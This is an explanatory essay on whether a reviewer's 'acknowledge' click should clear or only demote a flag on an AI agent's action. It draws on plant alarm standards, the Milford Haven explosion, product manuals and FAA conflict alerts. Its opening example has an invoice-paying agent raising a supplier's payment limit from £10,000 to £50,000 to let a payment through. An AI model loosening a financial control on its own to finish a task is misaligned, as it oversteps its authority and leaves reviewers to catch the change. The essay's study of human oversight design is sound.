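# Should Acknowledging a Flagged AI Action Clear the Warning or Only Lower Its Priority?

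## What acknowledging a warning can mean

Most alarm systems have a button for the person on duty to press after noticing a warning. Engineers call this acknowledging the warning, but they have never agreed on what it should do. In some systems the warning disappears. In others it goes quiet but stays on the screen, or doesn't change until the underlying problem is over. Process plants, hospitals, railways and air traffic control have handled this differently for decades. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, such as paying invoices, with little supervision. Many work under rules that flag certain actions for a person to review, so anyone who runs AI agents now faces the same choice. No published experiment seems to have compared the options for AI agents, so the case for any of them has to rely on analogy with the older industries.

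Suppose an agent of this kind works in a company's accounts department. An invoice for £42,000 comes in from a supplier whose payment limit is £10,000, and the agent raises the limit to £50,000 to let the payment through. Under the company's rules, every change to a payment limit is a *flagged action*, meaning an action that an AI system proposes or takes and that a rule, a monitor or the system itself has marked for human review. A chime sounds, and a red line appears at the top of a list on a reviewer's screen, with an "Acknowledge" button beside it. What should happen to the red line when she presses the button?

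### The claim and the signal

The red line shows that this supplier's limit has gone up and that the change may be wrong. It also draws the reviewer's attention through the chime, the colour and its place at the top of the list. The chime can stop while the limit is still wrong, and the line can keep flashing after someone has corrected the limit.

In its standard for hospital alarms, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020), which writes standards for electrical equipment, uses *alarm condition* for the problem the equipment has detected and *alarm signal* for the sound or light that announces it. Acknowledging an alarm stops only the sound, until the condition ends or a preset time runs out. It affects only the signals that are active when the button is pressed, so the next alarm will sound as usual. The committee that wrote the standard classes a signal about a condition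 the operator already knows of as one that calls for no action, and it regards such signals as bad for staff performance and for patients. This is the committee's judgement, given without measurements, but it explains why operators have a button to silence an alarm they have already heard.

Manufacturers use the words for the possible effects loosely. The table gives each word one sense and applies it to the payment limit.

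| Term | Meaning | What happens to the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | An operator's input recording that she has noticed the warning; what else it implies differs between systems | The reviewer presses the button |
| Silence | Stop the sound or flashing and change nothing else | The chime ends and the red line keeps its place |
| Clear | Remove the warning from the operator's display as finished | The line disappears |
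| Demote | Keep the warning on display with lower priority or a weaker signal | The line turns grey and drops below newer flags |
| Suppress | Stop a particular warning, or a class of warnings, from appearing | Changes to this supplier's limit no longer show up on her screen |
| Shelve | Suppress a warning for a limited time, after which it returns by itself | The line goes away until Monday morning |
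| Latch | Hold a warning on after its cause has gone, until someone resets it | The agent puts the limit back to £10,000 and the line stays |
| Re-alert | Restore an acknowledged warning to full priority when time passes or the situation changes | A second large invoice comes in under the new limit and the grey line turns red again |

Technical standards separate these actions in different ways. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes a common interface for factory equipment, has separate commands for silencing and acknowledging an alarm. Under its *5.8.7 Silence Method*, a server ignores the silence command if the alarm is making no noise. *A YANG Data Model for Alarm Management* (Vallin and Bjorklund, 2019), an internet standard for alarms on network equipment, defines "shelving" without a time limit. Operators write a filter, and every alarm that matches it moves to a separate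 list, where its state keeps updating but it sends no notifications.

### Four things the reviewer may mean

The least that pressing "acknowledge" can mean is "I have seen it". EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plant, defines acknowledging only as the action that "indicates recognition of a new alarm". *Alert handling, basics*, part of the documentation for the control-room software WinCC OA, says that an operator often has to acknowledge an alert to prove that he has seen it, although the press proves only that somebody pressed the button. This meaning is enough to justify silencing the chime, and perhaps lowering the flag's priority so that newer flags stand out. It doesn't justify clearing the flag, because the limit is still £50,000 and nobody has yet formed a view on whether it should be.

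She may instead mean "I am responsible for it", which is addressed to her colleagues as well as the system. The hospital standard treats responsibility separately. A nurse can accept or reject responsibility for an alarm, and if the nurse does neither within a set period, the system records responsibility as undefined. If the nurse rejects it, the system can send the alarm to somebody else. IEC notes that accepting responsibility is a different function from turning off the signal, although a manufacturer may let one trigger the other. For the payment limit, a claim of responsibility would justify lowering the flag's priority on every reviewer's screen and showing her name beside it. It would also justify a new alert if she went home without finishing, since her colleagues have left the flag alone because she said she would handle it.

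Acknowledging a warning can also mean "I have dealt with it", which claims much more than having seen it. The OPC Foundation's *4.3 Acknowledgeable Conditions* has an optional second command for this, called Confirm. When a motor overheats, for example, the operator acknowledges the alarm to record that he has observed the high temperature, lowers the load on the motor, and then confirms to record that he has acted. If the reviewer has put the limit back to £10,000, clearing the flag looks reasonable. In Vallin and Bjorklund's model, however, only the instrumentation can clear an alarm, so a "link down" alarm clears when the link comes up. Operators can only *close* an alarm, whether or not it has cleared. Systems that offer the full alarm summary keep a separate count of alarms that operators have closed while the fault persists, which is useful to a supervisor.

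Finally, she may mean "I judge it false". She has looked up the supplier's new contract, found that it allows for £50,000, and concluded that the agent did the right thing. The flag was then a *nuisance alert*, correct by the system's rules but of no use to her. Clearing this one flag is fair. Suppressing all flags on payment limits would need much more evidence than one contract, though a long run of such judgements would be a reason to review the rule. In Vallin and Bjorklund, "closed" covers both this case and the previous one, because an operator may close an alarm after taking corrective action or because it "can be ignored for other reasons". The operator can add a line of text to explain which, but need not. Whoever maintains the rule will want to know, because a log with one word for both cases cannot show how often the rule's flags lead a reviewer to reverse a change and how often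 they fall on harmless changes.

The risk is that the system treats an acknowledgment as meaning more than the operator intended. Suppose the reviewer is on the telephone and presses the button to stop the chime. If the system treats that as "dealt with" and clears the flag, the raised limit stays in force and no one will be looking at it. Treating an acknowledgment as meaning less than she intended does harm more slowly. If she has read the contract and settled the matter, but the flag stays in her list among thirty others she has also settled, a new flag is harder to spot.

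### One word in four products

In product manuals, "acknowledge" can cover several different actions. Unisys's Operations Sentinel, software that lets several operators monitor a set of computer systems, has a separate command for nearly every meaning. An operator who marks an alert as *seen* removes it from the overall alert state on her own console without accepting responsibility for it, and everyone else still sees it as needing attention. *Acknowledging* an alert means that she takes responsibility for it. All consoles then show the alert as acknowledged, and it stops counting towards the overall severity, but colleagues can still open it to check whether somebody is handling it. *Clearing* deletes the alert from the system's memory and from every console, and Unisys tells operators not to do it until they have resolved the cause. None of the three commands means that the operator judged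 the alert to be false. Automated responses can also acknowledge or clear alerts, so an "acknowledged" mark does not always come from a person.

With WinCC OA the company that installs the software chooses the meaning, and the operator lives with it. WinCC OA's *Alert states* lists five types of acknowledgement:

- Under "acknowledge deletes", the alert goes when the measured value returns to normal or when the operator acknowledges, whichever comes first.
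- A "not acknowledgeable" alert has no button, and only a change in the value ends it.
- Where the arrival of an alert ("came") is acknowledgeable, the operator's press serves mainly to stop the blinking.
- An alert "pair" needs both a return to normal and an acknowledgement before it ends.
- In the strictest type the operator must acknowledge the arrival and the departure ("went") of the trouble separately, the departure first.

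So the same click can clear a warning on one installation and do little more than silence it on another. An operator who moves between two plants with the same software would have to learn what the click does at each.

In Primex's OneVue monitoring system, acknowledging an alert clears it from a to-do list on the dashboard. If the equipment has not returned to normal after a period the customer sets, notifications start again. The acknowledgement stays in the equipment's history, together with any comment. When equipment is in alarm but missing from the list, colleagues have to infer that somebody has already acknowledged the alert and check the history to find out who. Staff can also acknowledge an automated phone call by pressing 1 or 2, which must often mean little more than that they answered the phone.

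Grass Valley's monitoring software for broadcasters shows a fault and its acknowledgement in separate colours. In Grass Valley's *Alarm Acknowledgment Scenarios*, a critical error turns both red. When an operator acknowledges the error, the acknowledgement turns green while the fault stays red, so other operators can see that the error persists and that someone is working on it. The green has a time limit. If the fault outlasts it, the acknowledgement goes back to red and the system logs a second alarm with a note that the issue has escalated once, at which point a script might text a supervisor. Grass Valley's *Alarm Acknowledgement* describes buttons for individual channels that change from flashing red to solid red when pressed, which demotes the alarm without clearing it. A less careful feature lets operators group alarms under a "virtual" alarm, and acknowledging the group acknowledges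 every alarm inside it, including any that nobody has opened.

### Conditions and actions

Primex and Grass Valley can bring a warning back because their equipment keeps checking. A freezer that is too warm is a continuing condition, so a sensor can read it again a minute later, and software can also decide when the problem is over. Microsoft's *What are Azure Monitor alerts?*, a guide to alerts in its cloud service, separates an alert's condition from the user's response. The system sets the condition to "fired" or "resolved", and the user sets the response to "new", "acknowledged" or "closed". For an alert on a measured quantity, the condition becomes "resolved" after three checks in a row find nothing wrong, regardless of the user's response.

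For some conditions, a return to a normal reading is not enough to clear the alarm. In Siemens' *Acknowledging Different Alarm Types*, written for people who run large buildings, a dirty-filter alarm ends when someone cleans the filter, without any acknowledgement. A frost alarm needs an acknowledgement and then, after the operator has removed the cause, a separate reset, because an important alarm might otherwise come and go unnoticed. The OPC Foundation's *4.8 Alarms* gives another reason for latching: some equipment needs a physical inspection or a series of tests before anyone can be confident that the trouble has passed.

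The agent's change to the payment limit, by contrast, was over in a fraction of a second, so there is nothing left to return to normal. Systems built around conditions handle such events awkwardly. Microsoft treats every alert on an entry in Azure's activity log as "stateless". The alert's condition stays "fired", and only the user's response can change, until Azure deletes the alert after 30 days. WinCC OA has "impulse" alerts for brief signals. One of the two versions has no "went" event, so the alert stays until the next impulse updates it or an acknowledgement deletes it. The OPC Foundation does not class the starting of a motor as an alarm. It calls it "just an action" for the operator to acknowledge, and acknowledging it implies only that the operator observed it.

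An action's effects may still last. The supplier's limit will still be £50,000 tomorrow, and a program can read that number as easily as a sensor reads a temperature, but it can't tell from the number whether the limit should be £50,000. The company could get around this by rewriting its rule to specify a condition, such as that no limit may stay above £10,000 without a second signature. The flag could then stay up until the signature arrived or the limit came down, and a program could check for either.

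Keeping a warning until its cause has gone works for the limit, but not for the £42,000 if the agent has already paid it and the supplier will not send it back. The cause ended when the agent paid, so no later reading will switch the flag off and the rule gives no stopping point. Leaving the flag up for ever is also a problem. Under the process industry's standard, as the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms* reproduces it, an alarm that stays on for an extended period, such as 24 hours, is "stale" and counts as a nuisance. Somebody has to decide when a flag on a finished action ends, and the reviewer's click is the obvious place to record that decision, provided she knew she was making it.

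## Process plant alarms: the warning stays until the condition ends

Alarms in refineries and chemical works are mostly about continuing conditions that instruments can keep checking, such as a tank that is too full or a reactor that is too hot. Plant engineers therefore let operators quieten an alarm by acknowledging it, but the warning normally stays until the condition ends.

The rule comes from two standards, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation (ISA) and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a guide to ISA-18.2 from Siemens, which sells control systems, ends its definition of an alarm with the words "requiring a timely response". If a condition requires no action from the operator, engineers shouldn't configure an alarm for it. In a plant that followed this strictly, every alarm on the screen would represent work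 that somebody still had to do, so removing one just because somebody had noticed it would make no sense.

### What the operator changes and what the process changes

Four of the alarm states in ISA-18.2 depend on whether the measured value is beyond its limit and whether an operator has acknowledged the alarm. An alarm is *normal* when the value is within its limit and there is nothing left to acknowledge. While the value is beyond its limit, the alarm is *unacknowledged* until an operator acknowledges it and *acknowledged* after that. If the value returns within its limit before an operator acknowledges the alarm, the alarm is *returned to normal but unacknowledged*. Acknowledging an alarm doesn't change whether the value is beyond its limit, which depends on the process.

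A *latched* alarm also needs a reset. In the remaining states, an alarm is out of normal use because an operator has *shelved* it, the control system has *suppressed it by design*, or maintenance staff have put it *out of service*.

| From | To | What happens | Who or what causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Unacknowledged | The value crosses its limit | Process |
| Unacknowledged | Acknowledged | Somebody presses "acknowledge" | Operator |
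| Acknowledged | Normal | The value returns within its limit | Process |
| Unacknowledged | Returned, unacknowledged | The value returns before anyone presses | Process |
| Returned, unacknowledged | Normal | Somebody presses "acknowledge" | Operator |
| Returned, unacknowledged | Unacknowledged | The value crosses its limit again | Process |
| Active, on an alarm that latches | Latched | The value returns, but the alarm stays on | Process |
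| Latched | Normal | Somebody resets the alarm after the value has returned | Operator |
| Any state | Shelved | Somebody shelves the alarm | Operator |
| Shelved | Whatever state the value now calls for | The set time runs out | Timer |
| Any state | Suppressed by design, and back | The plant enters or leaves a state in which the alarm has no use | Control system, following the process |
| Any state | Out of service, and back | Staff take the alarm out for repair or testing, then restore it | Maintenance staff |

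ISA-18.2 also recommends how to signal each alarm state. A new alarm has a sound, a colour, a symbol and a blinking light. Acknowledging it stops the sound and the blinking but leaves the colour and the symbol, so the alarm becomes less prominent without being cleared. The symbol is included because 8 to 12 per cent of men are colour-blind, by Siemens' figures.

In one row of the table, acknowledging an alarm does remove it from the screen, but by then the value is already back within its limit. PyAutomation, an open-source program that implements these states, keeps such an alarm on the screen so that the operator learns that something went wrong and has since stopped. Without that state, a ten-second pressure spike that occurred while the operator was looking elsewhere would leave nothing on the display.

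### An hour with a tank

In an invented example, a tank 10 metres deep has a High alarm at 8 metres and a High-high alarm at 9. The tank is filling at 5 centimetres a minute, and the shift changes at 05:55. The one real figure comes from ISA-18.2, which suggests that a level alarm should end only when the level has fallen 5 per cent of the instrument's range below the alarm point, here half a metre. This margin, called a *deadband*, stops ripples on the surface from switching the alarm on and off.

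| Time | Level | Event | Display under ISA-18.2 | Display if acknowledging cleared the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40 | 8.00 m | The level crosses the High limit | High: sound, colour, symbol, blinking | The same |
| 05:42 | 8.10 m | The first operator acknowledges and orders the inlet valve shut, but the valve sticks open | High: steady colour and symbol | Nothing |
| 05:55 | 8.75 m | The second operator takes over | High: steady | Nothing |
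| 06:00 | 9.00 m | The level crosses the High-high limit | High: steady. High-high: sound, colour, symbol, blinking | High-high only |
| 06:01 | 9.05 m | The second operator acknowledges | Both steady | Nothing |
| 06:05 | 9.25 m | A field operator closes a hand valve and starts draining the tank | Both steady | Nothing |
| 06:20 | 8.50 m | The High-high alarm ends | High: steady | Nothing |
| 06:40 | 7.50 m | The High alarm ends | Normal | Nothing |

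In the table, the second operator sees the steady High symbol at 05:55, checks the level and telephones the field operator, who needs ten minutes to reach the hand valve. If acknowledging the alarm had cleared it, the screen would have shown the warning for only three minutes of the hour that the High alarm lasts. She would have sat down to a screen with no warning, while the tank held 8.75 metres of liquid and her colleague believed the inlet valve was shut. She would have telephoned at 06:00, when the High-high alarm sounded, and the level would have peaked at 9.5 metres. On a tank without a second limit, the next sign of trouble would have been liquid overflowing at 06:20.

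The steady symbol helped only because she looked at it. It made no sound and did not blink, so she would have missed it if she had spent those five minutes reading the logbook. Only the second limit alerted her again. If a plant only keeps the warning on screen, operators can still see it, but nothing alerts them when an acknowledged problem gets worse.

The OPC Foundation's *Concepts*, part of an interface specification (OPC UA Part 9) based on ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, describes two ways for software to represent the second limit. One alarm can move from High to High-high, or both levels can be active at the same time, as in the table. If there is only one alarm, the acknowledgement of High must not carry over to High-high, or the worse warning would already be acknowledged when it appears. In typical alarm models, a move between levels can change the acknowledged state, but the details depend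 on the supplier's software.

A steady symbol also doesn't show what the first operator did about the level. Siemens notes that at the Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, the operator who came on shift had a three-line logbook entry to go on. A persistent warning would not have been enough there, because key level alarms also failed to warn the operators. In Siemens' own control system, a plant can require operators to comment before they acknowledge an alarm, and later users can add to the comments but not overwrite them. In the tank example, the second operator could have read "inlet valve ordered shut 05:42" beside a rising level and concluded that the valve had probably stuck.

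### Lights, horns and separate buttons

The same rule applies to the older annunciator, a panel of labelled lights with a horn or bell, which plants still install where they want alarms separate from the main control system. An older standard, ISA-18.1, gives letter codes to the sequences in which the lights and sounds go on and off. Precision Digital, an instrument maker, explains the three basic sequences.

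Under sequence A, automatic reset, the light goes out once the operator has acknowledged the alarm and the condition has ended. In Precision Digital's example, a tank five and a half feet tall has a float switch at five feet. When the liquid reaches the switch, the horn sounds and the light flashes. The operator can silence the horn while working on the problem, but the light stays on until the level drops below five feet. Under sequence M, manual reset, the operator must also press a reset button after the level has dropped. Sequence R, ringback, works like M but adds a distinctive light and sound when the condition ends. At 06:40 in the example above, A would turn the light off, M would leave it on until the operator came to the panel and reset it, and R would also alert her with the distinctive light and sound.

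None of these sequences lets the operator turn off the light while the tank is too full, but one optional setting makes acknowledgement a less reliable record that someone has seen the alarm. When one fault sets off a group of alarms, engineers often want to know which came first, and a "first-out" setting identifies it. Until the operator presses the button, version F1 of this setting automatically acknowledges the later alarms in the group, without horn or flashing, so an acknowledged alarm may be one that nobody has seen. Version F2 also suppresses the horn and flashing for later alarms but leaves them unacknowledged.

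*TM 55 1930 209 14P 11 80*, a US Army equipment manual, covers a system on which acknowledged readings stay at double brightness until they return to normal. Some monitoring systems also limit who can acknowledge an alarm. Workstations for people who are only meant to be informed of alarms can have a "silence" key instead of the operator's "acknowledge" key, presumably so that they can stop the noise at their own desks without acknowledging alarms on the operator's behalf.

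The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes similar distinctions for control rooms in nuclear power plants. Its staff review designs against the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), which has separate sections on silencing, acknowledging and resetting alarms. NRC separates these functions because it wants a crew to see at a glance whether an alarm is new, acknowledged or "cleared", meaning that the value has returned to normal. An operator may need to silence a horn before reading the alarm. If silencing the horn also acknowledged the alarm, other operators would think somebody had read it.

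If a pressure returns to normal and then crosses its limit again before anyone has reset the alarm, NRC wants the system to treat this as a new alarm, with sound and light. An operator who knows that the pressure has recovered may expect it to stay normal. NRC also asks for a short ringback signal for alarms where the crew must learn of a recovery at once, or where the deviation is expected to last for some time.

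Shared alarms raise a similar problem, because one light labelled "pump trouble" covers several faults. An operator who acknowledges the light because a bearing is hot has acknowledged only that fault. If the oil pressure then fails while the bearing is still hot, the NRC wants the light to flash and the horn to sound again. Engineers call this reflash, and without it the first acknowledgement would also cover later faults.

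The OPC Foundation's optional Confirm command, which records that an operator has acted, doesn't end an alarm either. The first operator at the tank could truthfully have confirmed at 05:42 that he had ordered the valve shut, and the level would still have kept rising. The specification also covers a value that crosses its limit several times in quick succession. Some plants with strict safety rules require an acknowledgement for every crossing, so the software can keep a separate record of each one until someone acknowledges it. The OPC Foundation accepts that an alarm may lose its comment or acknowledgement when a computer restarts, but it still requires any device in alarm to be reported. Losing the acknowledgement matters less because the operator can give it again, but he can't respond to an alarm that is no longer shown.

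### Standing alarms and floods

If only the process can end an alarm, an alarm whose condition never ends will stay on the screen. Engineers call these *standing alarms*. The condition may persist because the equipment is broken, the operator's remedy didn't work, or the limit is wrong for the way the plant is running. In many control rooms, Siemens notes, more than half of the standing alarms concern pumps, fans and other motors that are not running. The alarm for a pump that the plant doesn't need today looks the same as the alarm for a fault. An operator with forty such alarms gets used to ignoring them, and she could easily miss the steady High symbol for the tank as well.

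An *alarm flood* is a burst of new alarms that arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. When a nuclear plant trips, or shuts down suddenly, hundreds of alarms often arrive within several minutes, according to *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry. Persistence prolongs the effect of a flood, because each acknowledged alarm stays on the list until its own value recovers, but it doesn't cause the flood, since the new alarms would arrive even if the old ones were cleared. NRC asks for enough display space to show every high-priority alarm at once under the worst credible conditions, so that operators never have to scroll to find one.

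The best-known limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the plant users' association EEMUA wrote with input from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The current, fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). EEMUA says that ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 are both in line with the guide. *Alarm management by numbers*, from Emerson, another supplier of control systems, gives a typical set of limits for one operator and notes that plants often copy such figures directly from EEMUA.

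| Measure | Target | Act if above |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | 18 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 10 |
| Share of ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | 5% |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | 5% |

The daily and hourly targets are the same rate, one alarm every five minutes. All these measures count alarms as they arrive, so they are a poor guide to how many are still on the screen. A control room with sixty standing alarms and one new alarm an hour would meet every target in the table and still have an unusable display. A plant that keeps alarms on display until their causes end therefore has to count the standing alarms separately.

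### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of Sunday 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down all the units of the neighbouring Pembroke Cracking Company except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The explosion came about five hours later. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, pumps had been feeding flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare. The flare system couldn't handle the liquid, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, and the fires burned until Tuesday evening.

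According to the full investigation report of 1997, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion. That is one every two to three seconds, or about 25 times the rate at which a flood begins under the limits above. The operators did not work out in time that liquid was going into the vessel and not coming out. They gave up on the alarm system, which they found "more of a hindrance than a help", as quoted by Siemens. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms had made their response less effective, and that the control panel graphics gave them no proper overview of the process. It also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarms were one cause among several, and the investigation can't show what a better alarm system alone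 would have achieved.

Clearing alarms on acknowledgement would have shortened the operators' list, but they would still have had 275 alarms to acknowledge. At that speed, acknowledging an alarm isn't evidence that anyone has read or understood it. Any alarm about the filling vessel would have disappeared as soon as someone acknowledged it.

### Shortening the list by other means

The industry has kept the rule for acknowledgement and removes unnecessary alarms in other ways. Much of this work takes place before an alarm ever sounds, in a review that engineers call *rationalization*. They ask whether each proposed alarm indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator must act on it to prevent a particular consequence, and whether another alarm already covers the same thing. Siemens notes that a single instrument can offer six or more alarms, and that too many projects switch all of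 them on at default limits when one might do. The engineers record their reasons in a database so that staff can look up why an alarm exists years later. Without that record, staff might keep an alarm because it was "obviously put there for a reason".

Better settings help too. An alarm can be set to wait before it sounds, so that a brief spike in a measurement doesn't trigger it. Siemens cites a study by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, in which such delays and other changes to the settings cut the load on operators by 45 to 90 per cent. The delays may account for only part of that reduction. They also make real warnings arrive later. ISA-18.2 suggests starting with a delay of 60 seconds for a level alarm, and in that time the level in the tank above would have risen another 5 centimetres.

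Shelving is for alarms that malfunction during a shift. If a loose wire makes the High alarm come and go every few seconds, the operator can shelve it for a set time. Any system that offers shelving must also list every shelved alarm. In Siemens' system, the operator can enter a reason, and an icon lights up whenever any alarm is shelved. Shelving hides more than acknowledging does, but the operator must choose it deliberately, and it expires. The list matters most at a shift change, because an alarm shelved at 05:50 for eight hours stays shelved for the operator who takes over at 05:55.

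When a repair will take longer than a shift, maintenance staff can take the alarm out of service. They must record the reason and give details of any temporary alarm that replaces it. The system keeps tracking the state of alarms that are shelved, suppressed or out of service, but not of alarms that are disabled. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 no longer support disabling. The OPC Foundation's interface still allows it for older equipment, but the Foundation recommends against using it.

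These measures don't fully prevent alarm floods. ISA's *Applying alarm management* warns that even after a careful review, one event can set off several alarms at roughly the same time, and a plant may have more than one normal way of running. Suppression by plant state is meant for these cases. When a pump trips, for example, the control system can suppress the low-flow alarm that is bound to follow. When a distillation column fails, which can raise hundreds of alarms, the system can look up the column's state in a table engineers prepared beforehand and show only the most significant alarms. The method also works on standing alarms. NRC gives the example of a pump whose stopping may matter when a nuclear plant is producing power but not when it is on hot standby, so the alarm need only appear when the plant is producing power. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) refers readers to a separate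 ISA technical report on such methods.

Suppression logic depends on the control system being right about the state of the plant. At Milford Haven the system indicated that a shut valve was open, and suppression logic using that signal would have hidden or shown alarms on a false assumption. Under NRC's guidance, which allows for such mistakes, operators should know that the system has held alarms back and be able to call them up easily. The system may discard an alarm only if it has no operational significance, such as a low-pressure alarm from a pump that staff have taken out of service along with its pipework. NRC also suggests that designers consider a warning for when an expected alarm does not appear. The pattern of alarms after an emergency reactor shutdown is well known, so a missing alarm may mean that some equipment has not worked as it should.

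## US air traffic control: suppressing a conflict alert counts as acknowledging it

When a plant operator acknowledges an alarm, it normally stays on the screen, but US air traffic controllers can make an alert disappear even though the danger may remain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this suppressing the alert, and under its rules, the entry a controller makes to suppress an alert also acknowledges it. In 2007, FAA researchers proposed that a suppressed alert should return if the danger lasted or became more urgent.

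### How the alerts arise

A *conflict alert* warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. The minimum horizontal distance is five nautical miles at cruising altitude and three nearer the airports, according to UXPA Magazine's *Safer Skies*. At most altitudes, aircraft closer than that are still safely separated if one is at least 1,000 feet above the other.

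The programs that raise these alerts are complicated, but Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, reduce them to a few steps. The program takes the current position of each aircraft and projects its path forward, up to a limit called the look-ahead time. For each projected moment it works out the distance between the two aircraft. The alert comes on if, at any of those moments,

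projected distance ≤ required separation.

The look-ahead time must be long enough for a controller and a pilot to resolve most dangerous situations. A *minimum safe altitude warning* works the same way, except that the program compares an aircraft's projected altitude with the lowest safe altitude for that area.

Each aircraft on the radar screen has a data block, a label showing its call sign and altitude. In the terminal systems that Allendoerfer and colleagues studied, a red "CA" appears on the top line of both aircraft's data blocks during a conflict alert, and a sound draws the controller's attention to them.

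The program tracks where the aircraft are heading but often has no data on what their pilots are about to do. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards the same point from opposite directions, and one of them is due to turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds. The program has no access to that plan, so it raises an alert, which ends by itself once the aircraft turns. A shorter look-ahead time would avoid this alert, but some alerts about real conflicts would then come too late to act on. The designers accepted many needless alerts because failing to warn of a collision is far worse than a needless interruption.

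### What the entry means

Paragraph 5-13-1 of the FAA's handbook for controllers, Order JO 7110.65, applies to en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. It appears in *Section 13. Automation*. When a conflict alert appears, the controller must evaluate the reason for it without delay and take appropriate action. The controller may also suppress the alert for those aircraft. Suppressing the alert counts as acknowledging it and signifies that appropriate action "has or will be taken". The FAA's *Section 14. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* has the same wording for terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports.

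Under this rule, acknowledging an alert means much more than "I have seen it". A controller who makes the entry has either dealt with the conflict or promised to, but the entry doesn't record which. If she has already turned one of the aircraft away, she has little further need for the alert. If she plans to do so after finishing a call to another pilot, the alert disappears while the danger remains, and she has to remember to act. A controller who decides that the aircraft will miss each other anyway makes the same entry, presumably because the appropriate action is then to do nothing.

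The order bars controllers from suppressing a conflict alert at or for another control position without coordinating first. This matters most when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, the computer often lists the aircraft under the receiving controller while the pilot is still talking to the first controller. Each might assume that the other is handling an alert. Three of the accidents that led to their study happened within a few minutes of a handoff.

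The FAA reserves broader forms of suppression for aircraft that would otherwise set off alerts routinely. For altitude warnings, *specific* suppression removes one warning about one flight. *Indefinite* suppression stops the warnings for an aircraft, and controllers may use it only when they know the aircraft will be flying low enough to trigger them. Either entry counts as acknowledgement. For conflict alerts, en route controllers have a group suppression function for military aircraft on special operations. An older edition of the FAA order gives the example of air refuelling, in which a tanker and the aircraft it is refuelling have to fly closer together than the normal rules allow.

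At terminal facilities, the FAA uses "inhibit" for standing suppression and "suppress" for a specific alert. The FAA's *Section 6. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* gives managers broader authority, allowing them to temporarily inhibit the altitude warning function at their facility.

The same handbook has a stricter rule for some less urgent notices. En route controllers use a planning tool which, according to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, predicts aircraft trajectories from flight plans, winds and radar tracks. Coded marks on its lists show when an aircraft's altitude is wrong for its direction of flight, when a message failed to get through, or when a flight has a new expected departure time that somebody must pass on. The controller acknowledges each notice by removing its mark. Under paragraph *13-1-9. Acknowledgement of Automated Notification*,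 she may do so only after she has completed the action. The FAA's *Acknowledgement of Automated Notifications* (2016) introduced procedures for these notices in January 2016.

So a controller may remove a warning of a possible collision on a promise to act, but not a reminder to pass on a departure time. A conflict alert flashes and may sound while the controller is trying to talk to the pilots, so there is a reason to let her stop it before the aircraft have moved apart. The reminder is only a mark on a list, so it can stay until the work is done without interrupting anyone, and if it were removed early, perhaps nothing else would remind her. But the consequences of forgetting are far worse for the conflict alert, and the order provides no way to bring that alert back.

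### What controllers did about 785 alerts

The study grew out of accidents in which controllers had missed or mishandled warnings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reviewed 11 of them in its *Safety Recommendation* (2006). In ten, the pilots had apparently flown into the ground while still in control of the aircraft. The other was a mid-air collision near El Cajon, California, that killed three people. AVweb reported in *ATC Warnings Inadequate, NTSB Says* that the audible conflict alert at the control facility had come on twice. In some of the 11 accidents, the alert was timely but the controller didn't warn the pilot, and in others the alert itself was ineffective.

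Allendoerfer and colleagues studied alerts on ordinary days, using data from 5 en route and 17 terminal facilities. These facilities had logged 36,705 conflict alerts and 11,744 altitude warnings in the periods sampled. That was too many to study one by one, so for each facility the researchers mainly picked the hours and sectors with the most alerts. They listened to recordings of radio and telephone calls from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it. They could judge whether the controller had responded for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings. None of these came from two of the terminal facilities, whose recordings were missing or unusable.

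A response was any recorded communication that addressed the situation, such as telling a pilot to turn, pointing out the other aircraft, or calling another controller. One response to one aircraft was enough for the alert to count as answered.

| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts studied | 231 | 376 |
| Conflict alerts with no response | 62% | 44% |
| Conflict alerts estimated to be nuisance or unnecessary | up to 87% | up to 81% |
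| Altitude warnings studied | 46 | 132 |
| Altitude warnings with no response | 91% | 61% |
| Altitude warnings estimated to be nuisance or unnecessary | up to 97% | up to 87% |

None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for when a controller lets aircraft get too close to each other or to an obstacle. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they responded before the alert came on for 67 per cent of the aircraft concerned. For altitude warnings the figure was 68 per cent.

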